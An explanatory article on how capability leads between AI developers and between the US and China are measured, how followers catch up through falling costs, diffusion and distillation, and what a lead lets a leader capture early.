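# How a capability lead between AI developers shapes early capture of applications and strategic advantage

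## What a capability lead is

A capability lead is the advantage an AI developer or country has while its AI systems can do things that its rivals' systems cannot yet do, or do only badly. The developer or country with the most capable systems at a given time is the leader, and those behind it are followers. Companies and governments care about these leads because some uses of AI are worth a great deal to whoever gets to them first. People disagree about how much a leader can capture before its rivals catch up, and how much of that it keeps afterward.

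Nearly all of the argument concerns large general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains such a model at great expense on huge numbers of specialised chips, then charges people to use it for programming, research, office work and much else. People in the field call the computing power this takes "compute" and the most capable models at any given time "the frontier".

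### What "more capable" means

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance from its capabilities. Performance is a numerical measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Capabilities are the real-world problems the model can solve, such as writing working code. Performance improves smoothly as developers spend more on training, but a capability may appear abruptly and is harder to quantify. Researchers therefore estimate capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme.

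At the frontier, one AI system rarely beats another on every benchmark, so analysts combine many benchmarks into one score to compare overall capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes one such score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, publishes another, the Intelligence Index. Its October version uses nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that version with 58 points but had the best result on only three of the nine benchmarks. Five other models led the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first on a test of work in a computer terminal, though it scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5 overall.

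A composite score also depends on which tests it includes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run it, although Moonshot had yet to release the parameters. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader; on the new one, the gap is 12. Much of that increase presumably comes from the new tests, most of which have questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. Scores also depend on spending. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Any claim that one model is more capable than another is therefore relative to a particular scale, price and date.

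### Who leads at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete for first place, and all three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which one leads depends on the benchmark and the model's setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, but only at its most expensive setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. One setting down, the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), uses a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. It ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering.

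The same split appeared a model generation earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. However, Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Which model led therefore depended on whether a customer needed mathematics or software engineering.

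The lead between countries is steadier. American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A lead can be expressed in several ways, and it is easy to read too much into a figure like "seven months behind." The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best systems at one moment, measured on a common scale. Calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving.

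Suppose the leader scores 100 points on some scale and the follower scores 88, a capability gap of 12 points. The leader has been gaining two points a month, so it passed 88 six months ago, and the calendar lag is six months. The leader then stops improving. The follower has also been gaining two points a month, but only half a point of that came from its own research. The rest came from adopting what the leader had already shown to work, which adds one eighth of the remaining gap each month. That contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes just under four months to gain the first six points and more than seven to gain the last six. The catch-up time is about eleven months, nearly twice the calendar lag.

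Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between rival countries, starting with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. A follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Catch-up time can also fall while the gap stays the same. If both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to draw level at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months two years into it. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and don't measure any actual country, but they show why a leader cannot tell from the calendar lag alone how long it could pause before a follower caught up.

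### Diffusion and adoption

Capability diffusion is the spread, from the leader to other developers, of the ability to build or run systems of a given level. Falling costs drive much of it. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their account, a new capability first appears at the developer that spends most on compute, then companies with moderate budgets can afford it, and finally individuals can. The same efficiency gains also help the biggest spender advance, so a capability can diffuse widely without the lead disappearing.

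Adoption is the spread of AI use through firms, armed forces and households. A hospital that subscribes to Claude has adopted AI, but this has not made anyone there able to build or run such a model. Customers of all the flagship models of November 2026 send requests to the developer's or a cloud company's servers and cannot download the model. Diffusion can also outpace adoption. A laboratory may download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and match last year's frontier in a country where hardly any firm uses AI. Diffusion gives a follower a rival product, but a country gains output or military strength only through adoption.

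### Thresholds and windows

A capability threshold is the level of ability above which an AI system can do a given application well enough to be worth using. Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances needs its manuals in twenty languages. A translation tool that gets one sentence in ten wrong is almost worthless to this company, because someone who knows both languages has to check every line and could as easily have translated it themselves. If the tool gets only one sentence in several thousand wrong, the company can print the output as it is. The threshold lies somewhere between these two error rates, and improvements well below or well above it make little difference to the customer. The threshold also varies between customers, since a tourist reading a menu will tolerate far more errors than a printer of drug leaflets.

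Translating manuals is an obvious application, meaning one whose value everybody knows in advance and which needs only a sufficiently capable system. Suppose the leader's tool crosses that capability threshold in March and the follower's in September. The six months between are the window. If the leader uses them to sign manufacturers to three-year contracts, it has achieved early capture, which means gaining a prize or position from an application before a follower could compete for it. The follower has an equally good tool in September but must wait for the contracts to run out. If the manufacturers had paid by the page instead, they could have switched at once, and the leader would have gained little more than six months of revenue.

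The window for a threshold equals the calendar lag on the day the follower crosses it. The leader has to decide what to pursue on the day it crosses, before anyone can observe that lag, so it has to guess how long the window will be. Past lags are only a rough guide.

Chatbots are an example of a capability threshold. Pilz and colleagues observe that language models trained with little compute struggle to produce coherent sentences, while those trained with more write well enough to power a commercial product. The first developers to reach such a threshold face little or no competition until cheaper training lets others reach it. Pilz and colleagues add that at most thresholds, capability improves steeply but gradually rather than all at once. The window of low competition therefore has no sharp start or end, since the least demanding customers will buy earlier than the rest.

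A developer can also be well ahead without having crossed an application's threshold. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported a trial in which Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety gave AI systems real freelance projects. The best system did work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of its tasks, and the worst on 0.8%. The best succeeded about three times as often as the worst but still could not replace a freelancer. Models have improved a great deal since, but the same point applies to the current frontier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. The leader does not yet have a window for applications with a threshold that high.

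### Developers, countries and states

Three kinds of actor can hold a lead or want the benefit of one. A developer, such as Anthropic or Moonshot AI, trains models and decides what to build and whom to sell to. A country has a lead if its best developer is ahead of every developer elsewhere, and it can draw on all the developers, chips, firms and skilled people within its borders. A state, meaning a government with its ministries and armed forces, may have no frontier model of its own. The American state built none of the models named above, so it has to buy access from private developers, persuade them or compel them.

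A developer's lead is therefore not necessarily its country's. Some leads are only over domestic rivals. When Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described as the frontier changing hands, Anthropic mostly gained a lead over another American company. Developers also sell across borders, so if a foreign manufacturer can rent the best model on the day it is released, the first profitable use may well happen abroad.

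Developers also decide which customers can use which models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that apply through its security and life-science programmes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A government that wants to use such a model before a rival state has a comparable one needs either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to proceed without it.

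### Two opposed intuitions

A common intuition is that the leading developer will capture every valuable application. On this view, everyone knows which applications are valuable, so the leader can prepare for them and move as soon as its system is good enough, while followers can do nothing to stop it. In some contests a slight edge is enough. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a marginal speed advantage lets a trader exploit tiny market inefficiencies, and litigation, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. A leader might also extend its lead by using its models to build better ones. The most extreme outcome would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for complete world domination.

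A contrary view is that a lead of a few months hardly matters. Followers soon have systems just as good, and most hospitals, ministries and factories take longer than that to change how they work. Many tasks also have a ceiling beyond which further ability adds no value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a developer would gain no commercial advantage from a better one today. On this view, the leader pays for the expensive research, gets some good publicity for a short time and then competes on price like everyone else.

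The two intuitions disagree about whether a lead lasts long enough to capture an advantage, and whether the leader keeps that advantage once the follower catches up. The answers could easily differ between applications. Six months is a long time to search a rival's software for flaws but a very short time to re-equip an army. Customers who pay by the page may leave soon after the follower catches up, unless a patent or a long contract still protects the leader.

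## How far ahead the leading developers are

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. The same Chinese model can look two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts choose and how they convert scores into a lead in months.

### Points and months

The capability gap in points can change considerably while the lag in months barely changes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because it is measured from the date American models first passed 151.6, which the new release did not change.

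The follower's best score doesn't change between its releases, so the measured lag grows by a day every day, then drops when the follower releases a better model. A figure from the week after a big Chinese release will make China look closer to the United States than it usually is, and one from the week before will make it look further behind. Averaging over many months avoids this problem.

Converting points to months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader's monthly gain halves, a six-month lag equals half as many points. A follower that stays six months behind can therefore seem to be catching up when the leader has only slowed down, and its gap in points can grow when progress speeds up.

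### Epoch AI's estimates

To measure how far China trails the United States, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts how long ago an American model first scored more than one point higher. From 2023 to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The longest lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By the end of the period, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

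Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this comparison involves mostly the same companies as the one between Chinese and American models. It is therefore odd that the gap is four months here and seven months there.

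Part of the explanation is the statistical rule Epoch uses to decide when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch recalculates every model's score many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably a little worse can count as having caught up. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The 8-point gap also suggests that four months is on the low side, because Epoch compares it to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

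Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading American companies also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight flagship of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

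CAISI's method comes from scoring school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model answers correctly is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the right and wrong answers, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

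The individual results vary much more than a single figure suggests:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
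| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the tests and at least 33 points behind on the other three. PortBench and the puzzle set are held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so a developer could not have trained on them, which probably explains some of the difference. Ceiling effects explain some more, since two models that both answer nearly every mathematics question correctly will have similar mathematics scores, even if they differ widely on other tests.

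The eight-month figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each. If those weights apply to the nine tests alone, the three on which DeepSeek V4 did worst carry half the total weight. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad, but a different list fixed in advance could have given a different lag. CAISI also built PortBench itself and had not published a full description of it. Withholding the details helps keep a test out of training data, but it also meant that outsiders could not check whether PortBench was fair.

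The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the countries widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed it roughly steady. The eight-month lag is easier to believe than the widening gap because it is near Epoch's long-run average.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. A customer who needs only that level of ability may not care about the eight-month gap.

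Three months later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

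The difference was starker on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. For an attacker who needs that much control, the American models were above the capability threshold and Kimi K3 was below it, even though it scored 32% on the benchmark as a whole.

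UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, and their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was very uncertain because it depended on those 41 tasks alone. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at an American think tank, discussed the lag in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (31 July 2026). He read the assessment as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking, and he put China six to eight months behind overall. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models.

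### Reports of near parity

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a much smaller lead. According to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%. These figures appear to be based on ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

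A percentage means little on such a scale. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) points out that only the differences between ratings carry information. LM Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing a single prediction, and the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. The difference of about 40 points is more informative, because the usual formula converts it into a prediction that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but votes record which answers people like, and two models can be equally popular even if only one of them can break into a company network.

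The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar figure from Robert Lea, an analyst at the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. On 5 October he put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He was comparing scores on the benchmark LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If 100 is a perfect score, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the 3% gap in scores is also a 14% gap in points lost. Percentage gaps between scores also tend to shrink as both scores approach the maximum.

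Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The second range depends on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from early results. Agentic and short programming tasks, which Kimi K3 was good at, made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index at the time. Epoch's index draws on a wider set of tests, including difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

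Moonshot's choice of tests favored Kimi K3 even more. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts.

### The last months of 2026

Rankings went out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because American companies had released several better models. In October, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader. By 27 November it was 18 points behind, scoring 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

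The lag in months changed less. Ahmed cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and another estimate of up to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. These figures probably rely on some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Qian also relies on Epoch's index when she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is nowhere close to catching up. Still, broad sets of tests consistently give lags of around six to eight months, and reports of near parity mostly come from comparing percentages on narrower scales.

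### Leads between American developers

An American developer's closest follower is usually another American developer, and those leads are much shorter. In a 2026 note on GPT-4's lead, Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A rival that takes first place has reached the old leader's overall level by that day at the latest. The old leader's head start over that rival therefore lasted no longer than its time at the top, at least for applications that depend on overall ability.

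Trends for individual companies are a poor guide to who will lead next. In July, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis' index and projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 if the trends held. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had then passed it, and Moonshot was 18 points behind Anthropic.

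Raman and colleagues compared LM Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to twentieth place by 61% and the gap to fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the gaps did not narrow simply because the same few companies released more models.

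Their explanation is that developers improve most where they are weakest. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points there. In their mathematical model, each further investment in an ability brings a smaller improvement, so a follower with easy gains still available can catch up with a leader that has used them up. The data fit this account but do not prove that competition caused the convergence. Voters may also find it harder to tell good answers apart as all models improve, which would shrink rating gaps even if the gaps in ability on hard tasks stayed the same.

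Developers still differed in what their models did well. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 showed a relative strength or weakness that persisted in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at programming and mathematics. A company that loses first place overall may therefore keep its lead in the field an application needs.

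### Models that the public cannot test

These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test, but developers have access to their own models earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who took the date from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic launched it six weeks later, on 7 April, in a restricted programme. Claude Fable 5, which had about the same estimated ability, came out on 9 June. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had access to that level of ability 15 weeks before the public did, although the version they used in February may not have been the finished one.

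Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the fifteen weeks can't simply be added to the American lead of six or seven months. Public scores understate that lead only if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add about a month to the lead.

Public scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one that could run far more copies at once could make more use of them.

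The most useful figure for early capture is how long followers will take to reach the leader's current level of ability. By extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, 11 months after its restricted launch. Extending Moonshot's trend alone gave 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after the launch. Both forecasts depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on trends that may not last. If they are right, Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers at that level of ability is nearly twice the five-month lag that scaling01 measured for Kimi K3, and six weeks longer if counted from when Anthropic's staff first had the model.

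## How followers catch up

A follower can close the gap by doing its own research or by learning from the leader. A leader can make learning from it harder by hiding its methods and restricting access to its models, but it cannot stop rivals from making discoveries themselves. Two mathematical models help separate these routes. In one, falling costs let smaller developers repeat what only the largest could once afford. In the other, followers also copy what the leader has learned, which keeps them close behind but cannot by itself put them ahead.

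### Falling costs

Pilz and colleagues model performance as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on training. That money buys compute, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price of chips. The compute yields performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which depends on the quality of the training algorithms. Cheaper chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so the same money buys more performance each year.

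As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). The same improvements cause both effects, so improvements that let a small developer reach the old frontier usually also let a large one advance the frontier.

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, while AI chips doubled in computing power per dollar roughly every two years. Together, these rates would halve the training cost every six and a half months, and the cost of training the image classifier mentioned earlier fell at about that rate. Costs may have fallen similarly for language models. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million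 to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a hypothetical large developer that spends $800 million on training and is the first to reach some capability. If costs halve every year, a company with $100 million can reach the same capability three years later, and an individual with $800,000 can reach it in about ten. But after three years, the large developer's $800 million goes eight times as far as it did, so the developer has moved on to capabilities that the others can't afford.

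The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their budgets much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. The largest developers also employ more researchers, and some design their own chips, so they get some efficiency gains first. Followers can rent, download or imitate models they did not train.

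Pilz and colleagues qualify the value of the lead in three ways. One is that followers catch up when performance reaches the kind of ceiling described earlier, because more spending no longer helps the leader while costs keep falling for everyone else.

Winner-takes-all effects may let a leader keep its customers even after losing its performance advantage. In 2023, Google was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, which could make it inconvenient for customers to switch to an equally good rival. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale that a smaller company cannot match.

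Finally, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only what another loses. Besides trading and litigation, Pilz and colleagues mention entertainment, where companies compete for a fixed amount of attention.

### Learning from the leader

Falling costs alone don't easily explain why Chinese developers are so close to American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If training budgets differed by the same factor and costs halved every six and a half months, Chinese models would be four halvings, or 26 months, behind. The measured lag averages about seven months. This comparison is rough, since Chinese developers may devote more of their compute to their best models, and costs may fall faster for language models than they did for image recognition. Even so, the 19-month difference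 is hard to explain unless Chinese developers are also learning from American ones.

Gan's model includes this learning. Each month, the follower advances by an amount *a* through its own research and closes a share δ of the gap *G* through diffusion.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

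*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) exp(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Setting *G*(*t*) = 0 and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*)

With the numbers from the earlier example (*G*₀ = 12, *a* = 0.5 and δ = 1/8), the formula gives 8 × ln 4, or 11.1 months.

Gan also uses the formula in reverse, to work out how much a follower depends on diffusion. Let *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace was advancing at *a* + δ*G*₀, so its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

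(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the expression must equal 2, which makes *u* about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*) of the follower's progress, or about 80%. If the gap is 12 points and the follower gains two points a month, about 1.6 of those two points come from diffusion and 0.4 from its own research.

Nobody has measured this 80%. Gan took the length of the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12. With a four-month lead, the share rises to 94%, and with an eight-month lead it falls to 58%. The share is also very sensitive to the catch-up time, and the 12 months is a guess, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough to show how quickly a follower would catch up.

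If the leader keeps advancing at *v* points a month, the equation implies that the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where the follower moves as fast as the leader. In the earlier example, that is (2 − 0.5) × 8 = 12 points, or a lag of six months. If the leader doubled its speed to four points a month, the gap would grow to 28 points, but the lag would grow only to seven months, because the leader would cover those points faster. At any speed, the lag would stay below 1/δ, which is eight months here. This could be one reason the American lead has been steadier in months than in points.

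It also means that a follower cannot overtake the leader by diffusion. The follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and it can pass the leader only through its own research. The leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

### Publications, staff and open weights

Gan's δ combines every channel through which followers learn from a leader. Some of these channels have narrowed. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that by then efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees moving between companies, along with leaks and independent rediscovery.

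Staff moves between companies presumably help nearby rivals more than rivals abroad. That would fit with the much shorter leads between American developers, but those companies also have similar budgets and chips, which could also explain the shorter leads.

When a developer releases a model's weights, others get its abilities immediately, and the developer cannot take them back. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, giving companies everywhere a model they could not have afforded to train. In 2026, however, nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so open releases now mostly help developers who are behind China and do little to help China catch up with the closed American models.

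### Distillation

Distillation has become the most disputed channel. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and then reuse it.

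Distillation can't replace the rest of training. Developers first pretrain a model, which gives it basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute, then post-train it to do particular tasks well. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan links distillation mainly to post-training. A student model can acquire selected skills this way, but not all of its teacher's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

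OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users.

The American government took up the complaint on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.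 The companies allegedly hid their involvement by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

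At least some of the dates or model names in the advisory must be wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may still have distilled the older models on the list.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had just over five weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but Moonshot could hardly have built Kimi K3 around those answers.

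In July, before the advisory, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Its denial therefore did not address the agencies' detailed claims. The Chinese government rejected the claims as "unfounded accusations", according to The Korea Times, and said that many AI companies use distillation. Chinese officials had made a similar defence to American officials in July. The Chinese officials also said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, NDTV reports.

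American followers also train on a leader's output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

It is easier to establish that large-scale distillation happens than how much it helps followers catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American companies want protection from competitors and Chinese companies want credit for their research. Counting the tokens used for distillation doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how much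 worse the student model would have been without them.

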